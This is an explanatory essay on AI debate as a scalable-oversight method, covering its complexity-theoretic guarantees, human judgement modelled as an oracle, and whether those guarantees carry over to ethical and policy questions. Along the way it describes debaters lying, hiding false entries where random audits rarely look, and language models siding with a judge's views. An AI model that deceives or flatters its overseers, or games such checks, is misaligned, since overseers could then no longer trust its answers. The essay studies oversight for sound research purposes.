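# Whether the complexity-theoretic guarantees of AI debate extend to ethical and policy questions

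## The debate theorems and what they assume about the judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for their answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person who knows far less than either system, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is now one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

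Part of the appeal of AI debate comes from complexity theory, which has theorems about games of this kind. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. According to these theorems, the right answer wins when both debaters play as well as possible, even on questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone.

The theorems concern questions like how many prime numbers lie below a given limit. People might ask a capable AI system many questions that look different, such as whether a law is just or whether a policy's benefits outweigh its harms. Whether the guarantees extend to such questions depends on the assumptions the theorems make about the judge, which are easiest to see in the proofs.

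### The debate game

In the basic version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's win is the other's loss. Developers would train the systems by having them play many of these games against copies of themselves, the way the program AlphaZero learned Go. After training, developers can use the opening answers without running the debate.

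Both debaters can choose the same answer, since neither is assigned to lie. The hope is that both will choose the true answer because it is the easiest to defend. Irving and colleagues rest the method on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the idea with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Nobody lists all the considerations for and against every destination. The full case for the right answer is an enormous tree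 of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path down it. If both debaters pick their strongest move at every turn, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. For the same reason, the rules don't let a debater switch answers. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have lost, since Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

Similarly, a beginner at Go cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two champions play out the position and count the score at the end. The rules of Go take the judge's place, and everyone who applies them gets the same count.

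### P, NP and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues formalize the game by replacing the human judge with a computer program, H, that reads a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". The debaters have unlimited computing power. Since only the judge is limited, one can ask which problems a weak judge can solve with different kinds of help.

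With no help, H answers the question q directly, and the problems within reach form the class P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time. Now let an AI system submit something for H to check. Finding a timetable for a large school with no clashes may be very hard, but checking a finished timetable is quick. Problems of this kind form the class NP, and their answers have the form

∃x H(q, x) = 1,

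or "there is a submission x that the judge accepts". A lone system that proposes answers for approval can take the judge this far.

An opponent extends the reach further. Alice submits x, Bob replies with y, and the judge looks at both. Alice has a winning strategy if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is a move x such that for every reply y the judge still sides with her. The holiday question has this shape when the judge can compare any two destinations: the best destination is the one that no rival beats. Every further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and, as far as anyone knows, brings harder problems within reach. If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems within reach are exactly those in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

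PSPACE is a very large class of problems. It includes determining who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play, and predicting the state of a deterministic physical simulation after exponentially many steps, provided that each state fits in a modest amount of memory. It also contains all of NP, which contains all of P. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP and that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved either.

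### Theorem 1

The central result of the 2018 paper, Theorem 1, is that for any problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many moves solves L. The choice of judge can therefore depend on L. "Optimal play" means that each debater uses a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative against the best possible opponent.

The proof is two sentences long in the original because it rests on a textbook fact. For every L in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time program H, and a number of moves n polynomial in the length of q, such that q belongs to L if and only if

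∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

This formula can be read as a game in which Alice picks the moves marked "there is", Bob picks those marked "for every", and H announces the result. If q belongs to L, the formula is true, so Alice has a winning move at each of her turns, whatever Bob plays. If q does not belong to L, the formula is false. Negating it swaps "there is" and "for every", so Bob has a winning move at each of his turns, whatever Alice plays. Under optimal play, Alice therefore wins exactly when the true answer is yes.

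A quick program can referee a computation of exponential length if the debaters repeatedly halve the part in dispute. Suppose Alice claims that a simulation ends in a certain state after 2ⁿ steps, too many for anyone to read. She must also give the simulation's state at the midpoint. If her final state is wrong, at least one half of the run contains a mistake, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice gives the state at the midpoint of that half, Bob picks again, and after n rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out.

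### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the same mechanism with prime numbers. Testing whether one number is prime is quick, but counting the primes among all numbers of up to n bits means accounting for 2ⁿ numbers. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI in late 2019, uses a version small enough to follow by hand. One debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are actually 8 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

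Call the debater with the false total Alice. Bob asks her to split it. She says 5 primes from 1 to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. The second figure is correct, so Bob challenges the first. She splits her 5 into 3 primes from 1 to 5, which is correct, and 2 from 6 to 10, which is not. Barnes and colleagues stop there, with an interval that a judge can check at a glance. Continuing down to a single number gives this sequence of challenged claims:

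| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 to 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

Alice has now claimed that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 times 3, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she had to put it somewhere, because if her two parts add up to a false total, at least one part is false. If she had opened with 8, she could have answered every challenge truthfully, and Bob could not have won. The judge only has to do a few additions and one primality test, and this work barely grows with the size of the question. For numbers of up to 100 bits, the debate takes about a hundred rounds, while a direct count would have to check about 10³⁰ candidates.

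In the original version of this toy debate, the debater with the false total used an ambiguous phrase, the primes "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, it does contain 2 primes, 5 and 7, but it overlaps with the other range and the split counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the ranges fit together, but the count of 2 is false. A debater who can switch between the readings can evade both objections. Barnes and colleagues address this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions separate copies of the opponent that cannot communicate with one another. When asked what "between" meant, the copy had to commit to one reading and chose "greater than 5 and at most 10", which made the count false.

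### How little the judge has to read

Theorem 1 establishes which problems a debate can decide, but not how much of the debate the judge has to read. This matters if the judge is a person with limited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little of it.

Their setting is a fixed function f that takes n bits and returns one bit, and everyone involved knows what f is. For a given input x, Prover 0 argues that f(x) = 0 and Prover 1 that f(x) = 1 ("prover" is the term for a debater in this literature, and "verifier" the term for the judge). Over k rounds they take turns writing bits, α₁, β₁, α₂, β₂ and so on, with Prover 0 writing the αs. The verifier M may read at most ℓ bits, from the input and the transcript together, choosing each bit in the light of those it has already read, and then outputs a verdict.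 This arrangement counts as a debate for f if two conditions hold:

- whenever f(x) = 1: ∀α₁ ∃β₁ … ∀αₖ ∃βₖ M(x, α, β) = 1
- whenever f(x) = 0: ∃α₁ ∀β₁ … ∃αₖ ∀βₖ M(x, α, β) = 0

In other words, the prover arguing for the truth can force the correct verdict whatever the other prover writes. The *debate query complexity* of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which such a debate exists. It counts only what the judge reads, and k is unlimited, so the debaters may write as much as they like.

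The upper bound on this quantity comes from a leaner form of cross-examination, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, had already used: one debater writes out an entire computation, the other names one mistake, and the judge checks only that place. To apply it, think of f as a circuit, a network of s gates in which each gate takes two bits and produces one according to a fixed table (an AND gate, for instance, gives 1 only if both inputs are 1). The 2026 paper proves that

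DQC(f) ≤ log(s) + 3,

with the logarithm to base 2. Alice, who argues for 0, writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her record or names one gate. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log(s) bits because that many bits suffice to single out one gate among s. Three more bits give the value Alice wrote for that gate and the values of its two inputs. If the three do not fit the gate's table, Bob wins. Bob also wins if he has named the final gate and Alice's own record shows a 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

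To see that this works, suppose first that f(x) = 0. Alice writes the true values, so every gate matches its truth table, the final gate shows 0, and Bob has no gate to name. Now suppose that f(x) = 1. If Alice records every gate correctly, the final gate shows 1 and Bob names it. If she writes 0 for the final gate, at least one gate has a value that does not follow from its inputs, and Bob names that gate.

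For a circuit with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, Alice writes more than a million bits, and the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 of them. Doubling the size of the circuit means the judge reads one more bit, so for a circuit with about a billion (2³⁰) gates, the judge reads 33.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then extend the result from small circuits to everything that debate can efficiently decide. Their main theorem is that PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of functions with DQC(f) ≤ O(log n). The "/poly" means that the machine also receives a polynomially long advice string, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. In one direction, the proof uses Theorem 1, by which a PSPACE problem has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, whose work is itself a circuit of polynomial size m. After that debate, Alice writes out the judge's whole computation gate by gate, Bob names a gate,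 and a new judge checks it with log(m) + 3 queries. In the other direction, a judge who makes only O(log n) queries can look at only polynomially many places across all possible debates. The debate can therefore drop the rounds that the judge would never read, and an advice table of polynomial length can describe everything the judge does.

The paper gives a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however hard the problem is. That figure is a little low because it leaves out the constant in O(log n). If the original judge's circuit has n² gates, the bound for the same input is 43 queries. That is still very little to read, and no method could do much better. The same paper proves that any function that depends on all n input bits needs at least log(n) queries, and that a judge who picks bits at random saves at most about three.

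Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) studied an earlier version of this idea outside AI. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, they imagined a voter with time to hear only a few sound bites of a debate between two candidates. They proved that such a voter, by tossing O(log n) coins and reading a constant number of bits of the debate, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with a small chance of error. That constant excludes the bits the voter reads from the input x. The 2026 count includes them, which is why it is logarithmic rather than constant.

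### What the theorems take as given

Both the 2018 and the 2026 results assume a fixed function. Whether x belongs to L, or what f(x) is, is settled before the debate begins and does not depend on what the debaters argue. The proofs use this at every step. Bob can expose Alice's false count of primes because each range has a true count, so a false total must contain a false part. In the circuit debate, each gate has one correct value given its inputs, so a record with the wrong final output must contain an error at some particular gate. A fixed rule that returns yes or no for every input is called a predicate, and "this number is prime" is a clear example.

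The theorems also assume a judge who applies the rule without mistakes. Irving and colleagues list this among the simplifications of their model, in which judges are "limited but free of error". The assumption matters because a debate reduces a very large question to a very small one, and the answer to the small one decides the outcome. A judge who believes that 9 is prime will accept a false count of the primes up to 20, even if the judge is right about every other number, because a debater defending an inflated count will steer the debate to 9.

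In practice, debate can work even when the judge is somewhat fallible. In the one experiment of the 2018 paper, the judge was a program that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It got 59.4% of images right from six random pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels instead, one arguing for the true digit and the other committed in advance to a false one, it picked the true digit 88.9% of the time. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by pointing to a blank. The researchers could measure the judge's accuracy and see where it failed because every image came with a correct label.

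The theorems also assume optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power, who never miss a winning move. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will reach this standard. They hope, without claiming to have a solid argument, that debaters who come close to it will also come close to honesty. They also note that a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) raises a similar objection, that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic.

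Much of the theory since 2018 has gone into relaxing this last assumption. The 2023 protocols let the honest debater win with a polynomial amount of computation even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and they model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions in one step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol that aims to restore the strong worst-case guarantees of the original game, after an intermediate design offered only weaker ones. This work makes the assumptions about the debaters more realistic but does less for those about the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how asking a human questions about values would affect their query count.

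Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only". They take the results to show that the judge's weakness need not be what limits debate in principle, and say that experiments are still needed to find out whether real people can judge real debates well enough. They add that one can easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in photographs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

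The debate theorems promise that optimal play leads to f(x), the correct answer to question x under a rule f fixed in advance. For "Is this number prime?", a short program can compute f, and two people who disagree can find out which of them made a mistake. A debate over "Is this tax fair?" can take exactly the same form, though nobody wrote down a rule for fairness beforehand. Suppose a city plans a flat daily charge on cars entering the centre. Alice calls it fair. Bob objects that it takes a larger share of a cleaner's wage than of a banker's. Alice answers that the revenue will pay for buses the cleaner could take instead. They narrow the dispute to one small question, perhaps whether better buses make up for the charge to someone who works at night, and the judge answers yes or no. Another judge with the same facts might give the opposite answer and defend it. It is therefore unclear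 what f could be other than the judge's own contested judgement, and whether the theorems' promise is still worth anything if that is all f is.

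## The view that the guarantees carry over because human judgement is the standard

One reply is that f can be human judgement, and that the guarantee is then very valuable. On this view, people who ask whether a charge is fair want the answer they would reach themselves if they had the time and knowledge to think it through. If debate gives them that answer with an amount of work they can manage, it has done what they asked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate makes the best theoretical case for this view, because it lets the rule under debate include appeals to human judgement.

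The paper's motivating example is a language model that drafts a law. Laws use ordinary language and refer to things in the world, so people have to interpret them, in the worst case a judge in court. Small mistakes can be expensive (the paper cites multimillion-dollar losses from misplaced commas), so every passage of a very long document has to be right, where "correctness is defined by human judgement". Yet no developer could afford to have experts read a whole statute closely to label one training example.

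*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same research, adds a case that involves more than slips. Robert Moses held no elected office, but he drafted New York State laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who sponsored and passed these laws did not realise how much power they gave him. As a remedy, the post suggests involving an equally competent "anti-Robert Moses" in the drafting.

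The example suits this view well, because if every competent lawyer judged, after full reflection, that a clause failed to do what the legislature wanted, it is hard to see what could still make the clause correct.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, a black-box function O that takes a question of l bits and returns a one-bit answer. A procedure M runs for T steps, during which it may query O. In practice, M would be a set of instructions in ordinary language, and O would be human judgement together with any other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. Mᴼ(x) denotes the result of running M on input x with access to O.

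This gives a candidate for the missing f. People can write down a procedure M for thinking about fairness, with as many appeals to human judgement as they like, instead of a rule for fairness itself. Then f(x) is whatever the procedure returns, Mᴼ(x), which is the judge's considered verdict. Running M in full may be impractical, because up to T of its steps could be questions to a person. The debate is meant to reach the same result with very few questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the training goal as giving the AI systems the same incentives they would face if human judgement were unlimited.

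Some questions outside ethics also depend on human judgement. Another example in the 2023 paper is a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and no program defines "clear". Anyone who accepts debate for the caffeine review therefore already accepts a standard that rests partly on human judgement.

### Why a black box calls for two debaters

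A weak judge can also check a PSPACE problem through an interactive proof, in which a single powerful prover tries to convince the judge, who can toss coins and ask follow-up questions. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that interactive proofs can check exactly the same problems as debate. If the theorem applied to human judgement, a human judge would need only one AI system instead of two debating each other.

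The proof of IP = PSPACE needs the formula for the rule in question. It turns the formula into a polynomial, for instance by replacing "and" with multiplication. The judge can then evaluate the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1, where a false claim is very likely to be exposed. If the rule is a black box, as human judgement is, there is no formula to convert. A person can say whether a charge is acceptable for someone who works at night (1) or someone who doesn't (0), but can't judge a case where "works at night" equals 7.

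*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) uses a simple problem to show that the loss is real. A black box holds a yes or a no for each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and the problem is to decide whether the number of yeses is odd. A computer with little memory can do this by going through the entries one at a time, so the problem is in PSPACE. Suppose a lone prover can convince the judge that the number is odd whenever it is. The judge has time to look at only a tiny fraction of the entries, so the judge will probably never look at some particular entry. Changing that entry makes the number even, but the prover can respond as before, and the judge will accept the now false claim more often than the definition of an interactive proof allows. Chang and colleagues proved that if the entries are random, this kind of failure occurs with probability 1.

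Two competing debaters can solve the same problem the way they counted primes. They halve the range in dispute until they disagree about a single entry, which the judge can look up.

The PCP theorem has the same weakness. It shows that one can write the solution to any NP problem so that a judge who reads a few random bits has a good chance of catching a mistake. Fortnow (1994), in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, constructed a black box for which this fails, even if the number of bits the judge may read is any fixed power of the problem's length. He also gave evidence that the missing algebra causes the failure, since IP = PSPACE holds again for black boxes that supply the values of the polynomial as well as yes-or-no answers.

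Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, observed that two competing players and a judge who can read the whole debate decide exactly the PSPACE problems, whatever black box they all have access to. This result does not carry over to debates in which the judge reads only short excerpts. With a random black box, a judge whose reading is limited to any fixed power of n cannot read enough, because the string that determines the answer can be longer than that limit. A judge of ethical debates will likewise have to read at least one whole question.

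These results do not prove that a lone AI adviser must fail, because IP = PSPACE holds for some black boxes and human judgement is not a random one. But a guarantee for a lone adviser would have to use some known structure in human judgement, and nobody has written such a structure down. The main technical argument for debate on ethical questions is that adding an opponent gives a guarantee that holds even when nobody can state the rule behind human judgement.

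### The protocol

The simplest protocol in the 2023 paper works like the circuit debate, except that some steps are questions for human judgement. It assumes that the same question always gets the same answer, though the paper has another protocol for judges whose answers vary. Alice claims that Mᴼ(x) = 1, and Bob disputes it.

1. Alice writes out a transcript of the whole run of M on x, one entry per step. Where M puts a question to human judgement, she writes the answer she predicts the judge would give.
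2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries that it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that one step. If the step is a question to human judgement, the judge answers it. Alice wins if her entry is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

A protocol of this kind has to meet two conditions:

- *Completeness:* if Mᴼ(x) = 1, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
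- *Soundness:* if Mᴼ(x) = 0, an honest Bob keeps Alice's probability of winning down to at most s, whatever Alice does.

Here c must be above one half and s below it. The simple protocol achieves c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins. As in the circuit debate, this is because a transcript with a false result must contain a faulty entry, which Bob can find by running M himself.

The judge answers at most one question, however long M runs. The honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, only slightly more than the time T it takes to run M once. The judge's work grows with the length of a single question and only logarithmically with T.

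The theorem holds for every function O from questions to answers, so the proof is the same whether a question is about traffic or justice.

### A congestion charge

Suppose the city council in the earlier example wants to know whether its flat charge, now set at £10 a day, is fair. It writes a procedure, M, that divides the people affected into 50 groups and uses 200 steps for each, or 10,000 in all. For each group, M refers five factual and three evaluative questions to human judgement, which makes 250 factual and 150 evaluative calls in total. In the other 9,600 steps, M looks up figures, does arithmetic and applies the council's rules. A group passes if all three evaluative answers are yes, and M returns "fair" only if every group passes.

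Alice argues that M returns "fair". Her transcript has 10,000 entries. Steps 6,001 to 6,200 deal with hospital cleaners who work at night, and include these:

| Step | What M requires | Kind of step | Alice's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,012 | Divide the charge (£10) by the pay for a shift (£100) | Arithmetic | 10% |
| 6,050 | Does the staff survey show that most of these cleaners drive to work? | Factual call | Yes |
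| 6,120 | Will the planned night bus run when their shifts end? | Factual call | Yes |
| 6,180 | Is a charge of 10% of a shift's pay acceptable for this group, given the new bus? | Evaluative call | Yes |
| 6,200 | Update the running result | Council's rule | Fair so far |

Suppose all of Alice's entries are right except the one at step 6,180, where the judge, if asked, would answer no. The full procedure would then return "not fair". Bob names step 6,180. The judge reads that step's question and the entries it relies on, the 10% and the bus, and answers no, so Bob wins.

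Alice could try to hide the problem at another step. She could write 2% at step 6,012, so that step 6,180 concerns a charge of 2% of a shift's pay, which the judge would accept. Her entry at 6,180 would then follow from the earlier steps, and Bob would gain nothing by naming it. But he can name step 6,012, and the judge can check it by dividing 10 by 100. Alice could instead record the judge's "no" accurately but leave the running result at "fair so far". Bob would then name step 6,200, where the council's rule requires a different entry. In both cases the judge settles the debate without answering any ethical question.

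Suppose the judge would answer yes at step 6,180 and every other entry is also right. Bob may still name that step, perhaps hoping the judge will find the charge harsh. The judge answers yes and Alice wins, as she would if Bob named any other step.

In the debate, the judge answers at most one of the 400 questions. If each answer takes 15 minutes of careful thought, the full procedure needs 100 hours of human judgement and the debate needs at most 15 minutes. If the council doubled the number of groups, the full procedure would need 200 hours, but the debate would still need at most 15 minutes. By the theorem, the outcome under optimal play is Mᴼ(x), the result the council would have got by running all 10,000 steps and having the judge answer all 400 questions.

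That guarantee is relative to the procedure. If the council let M return "fair" when up to three groups failed, the verdict might change, and the guarantee for the new one would be just as good. The theorem takes the procedure as given and does not establish whether any procedure of this sort can capture ethical reasoning.

The council might also want a design for a fair charge instead of a verdict on the one it has. The theory covers this with NPᴼ, the version of NP in which the checker may consult an oracle. A problem is in NPᴼ if the answer for an input x is yes exactly when some proposal w of reasonable length gives Mᴼ(x, w) = 1. Alice proposes a design, such as a £10 charge with an exemption for night workers, and writes the transcript of M checking it. The debate continues as before, and the judge still answers at most one question.

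Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider problems of this kind arguably the most important for safety, because they include cases where an AI system proposes a plan and argues for it. The proposal can even include the procedure, as in a variant of the caffeine example where the researcher supplies only the question and Alice supplies a plan with a step-by-step justification. M then consists of checking that each step of the justification is clearly correct and carrying out the plan.

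The theorem guarantees only that a winning proposal passes the council's check. Another proposal might pass by a wider margin or cost less. The theorem also assumes that the honest debater already has a good proposal, and it excludes the time needed to find one.

### Values and reflection

The congestion example treats the judge's answer as the standard for what is acceptable. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, defend a standard of this kind. By human values they mean, roughly, whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and with allowance for differences between groups. They take no position on whether some actions are objectively good, whatever people think of them. Developers have to train on something, and human judgement is available, whereas objective good is, in their words, "not yet available as a target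 for AI training".

Irving and Askell assume that human values are too complex for simple rules, partly because values and facts are hard to separate. They believe that even hard questions have a right answer, which is the one a person would give with their biases pointed out, all the knowledge in the world and as much time to think as they wanted. They identify this with what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They don't use people's first answers as the standard because people have biases, often lack the relevant knowledge, and don't have enough time to think through a problem such as designing the best transit system.

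A deliberation procedure is a finite stand-in for that ideal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly describe their results as covering any problem whose solutions people could verify through extremely extensive reflection. The oracle model also allows people to change their minds in response to arguments. Irving and Askell suggest that people may answer "Do you prefer A or B?" less accurately than the same question asked in light of a particular argument. In the model these are two different questions, so O can answer them differently without contradiction. A judge may first think that a flat charge is fair because everyone pays the same, but at step 6,180 the judge has to consider it alongside the cleaner's wage and the night bus. M can therefore correct first reactions, provided its writers included the considerations that matter.

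The match is imperfect because reflection can change a person, while O is the same function at step 1 and at step 10,000. Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, and they expect individuals and cultures to keep disagreeing after reflection. When an answer depends on such a disagreement, they want an AI system to choose an action that is reasonable on either side or return the question to humans for more deliberation, and they think waiting is usually a safe fallback. A city can usually leave its roads as they are for another year. But M as defined returns only yes or no, so a council that wanted the option to defer would have to add it to the procedure, for example by asking whether reasonable people would disagree.

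Irving and Askell also expect debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias could end up with better answers than they started with, while one who welcomes statements that reinforce the bias could end up with worse ones. They suspect that debate works above some threshold of ability, but they do not know whether people are above it. The theorem cannot settle this, because it holds for good and bad judges alike. Critics conclude that it guarantees only faithfulness to the judge. Proponents of the view discussed here respond that a better judge or a better procedure will lead debate to better verdicts.

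### Whether the debaters can predict the judge

The protocol requires Alice to write down 400 answers that nobody has given yet, and Bob to know which of them the judge would reject. In the proofs, both debaters can consult O whenever they like, and each query counts as one step. In practice, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, the debaters would have to predict the judge from what they learned in training, and only the judge's own questions would go to real people. After training, no people would take part, and users would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected.

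The predictions have to be very good. Suppose Alice is honest and predicts each answer correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all 400 are right is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. In the other 98% of cases Bob can win by naming a wrong entry, even if correcting it would leave the final result unchanged, because the judge checks only that step. At 99.9% accuracy the chance of a clean transcript rises to 67%. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, they may also share the same mistaken picture of the judge. Bob would then let a wrong entry stand because he believed it too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may attribute too much power to the debaters here, and leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would do. (Their protocol for varying answers does tolerate small errors in predicted probabilities.)

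In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) turn this worry into a general objection. They argue that earlier theory shows a winning strategy exists exactly when the debater's answer is correct, but not that training will find that strategy. In their model, the debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. In each round, they get a new question, one of them proposes an answer, and both argue. They then see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count how often the proposed answer is wrong.

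In one example, a question has two possible answers, and the proposer can use one of two arguments. With the strong argument, the judge reaches the true answer whatever the opponent replies. With the weak argument, the verdict depends on the opponent's reply. The proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument with probability 1/4. In the worst case, the opponent loses every round whatever it does, so an opponent that minimizes worst-case losses counts every strategy as optimal and has no incentive to attack the weak argument. If it concedes, the judge confirms the wrong answer, the proposer has no reason to change, and the mistake repeats forever. With an opponent that concedes in this way, the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at least T/4.

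In this example, the problem is solved if the opponent instead minimizes regret, meaning the losses it could have avoided. It then attacks the weak argument, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5. In another example, opposing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even if they minimize regret, while debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge thinks make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. For any d, they construct a set of judges that cooperating debaters can learn with at most d mistakes, but for which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k times d.

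These examples are worst cases, built from judges whose behaviour on one question may reveal nothing about how to win the next. Human judgement has far more pattern than that, and language models have already been trained on a great deal of it. The examples therefore don't show that training by debate will fail with human judges, only that the theorem cannot rule it out. Doubly-efficient debate limits how much the honest debater has to compute, but it counts each query about the judge's opinion as a single step, so the limit leaves out the work of finding out what the judge thinks.

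The objection applies to factual debates too, but it is more serious for ethical ones. At step 6,120, Alice can read the bus timetable and rely on a competent judge to read it the same way. At step 6,180, if human judgement is the standard, she can consult only the judge. Treating human judgement as the standard therefore allows the theorem to apply to ethics, but its demand on the debaters is hardest to meet there.

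Developers can at least measure how well the debaters' entries match human judgement without an answer key for ethics. They can draw entries at random from many transcripts, ask people the same questions and count the disagreements. If people agreed with all of about 3,000 sampled entries, developers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.1%. However, a random sample would reveal little about rare and unusual questions, and a dishonest debater would have an incentive to place its false entries there.

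## The view that the guarantees promise faithfulness to the judge and not truth

One can accept what the theorem proves about the council's procedure and still deny that it proves anything about fairness. On this view, debate guarantees only that its verdict will be faithful to the judge, meaning that it will match what the judge's own judgements imply. If those judgements are wrong, the verdict can be false. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) comes close to stating this view when it describes formal analyses of debate as treating human judgements "as defining what is correct". The proofs also support the view, because the oracle theorems hold for every possible judge and Theorem 1 lets the theorist choose the judge.

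### A prejudiced judge gets the same guarantee

Suppose the council can ask either of two judges, Carol and Dan, who would give the same answers to 399 of the 400 questions in its procedure. They differ only at step 6,180, on whether a charge of 10% of a shift's pay is acceptable for cleaners who work at night. Dan has thought about what that money means to someone on a cleaner's wage and answers no. Carol answers yes because she gives the interests of cleaners no weight. Every other group passes with either judge.

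The full procedure returns "fair" with Carol and "not fair" with Dan, because the charge counts as unfair if it fails for even one group. The debate gives the same results, because a transcript that ends in "fair" must contain a wrong entry if Dan is the judge but not if Carol is. Under the theorem, each verdict is correct for its own judge.

The proof applies equally to all the judges because it assumes only that each judge is consistent. In the proof, a result is "wrong" if it differs from Mᴼ(x), and an answer in Alice's transcript is "wrong" if the judge would not give it.

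This is even clearer in the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for judges whose answers vary. In the caffeine review, Alice has to estimate how likely a human is to say that a study contains a clear flaw. Suppose she says 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters answer the question, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. If most raters miss a serious flaw, Alice loses if she expected them to see it.

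In the theorem's sense, an "honest" debater is therefore one who reports the judge's answers accurately. Suppose an AI system in Alice's position has good reason to think Dan is right about the cleaners, and writes "no" at step 6,180 with Carol as judge. Bob names the step, Carol answers yes, and the system loses. Training with Carol would reward the system for calling the charge acceptable.

Language models already show some tendency to side with the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment on questions with no known right answer. The researchers first recorded what a model believed, then gave the judge a persona likely to believe the opposite and let the model choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side. However, they were more persuasive when they defended their original beliefs,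 so siding with the judge hurt their chances of winning.

None of this shows that debate's verdicts are false. The theorem holds for every judge, including a wise one. Similarly, a valid argument with a false premise can lead to a false conclusion, and nobody considers that a flaw in logic. The example of Carol and Dan shows only that any wisdom in the verdict has to come from the judge or the procedure. The example would work equally well with a factual question. If the two judges had disagreed at step 6,120, about whether the night bus will run when shifts end, they would also have received opposite verdicts under the same guarantee.

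Some proponents of debate already list the judge's quality as a separate requirement. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), outlines how developers might argue that a system trained with debate is safe. It names "good human input" as one of the argument's requirements besides debate itself.

### Every judge makes debate solve something

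The other argument concerns the order of the claims in Theorem 1:

for every problem L in PSPACE, there is a judge H such that debate with H solves L.

A theorist who wants to count primes starts with that problem and then writes a suitable program to judge the debate. On ethical questions, the judges come first. The council has Carol, Dan and perhaps a few others, and it needs to know what problem a debate in front of them would solve. Such a problem always exists, however good or bad the judges are.

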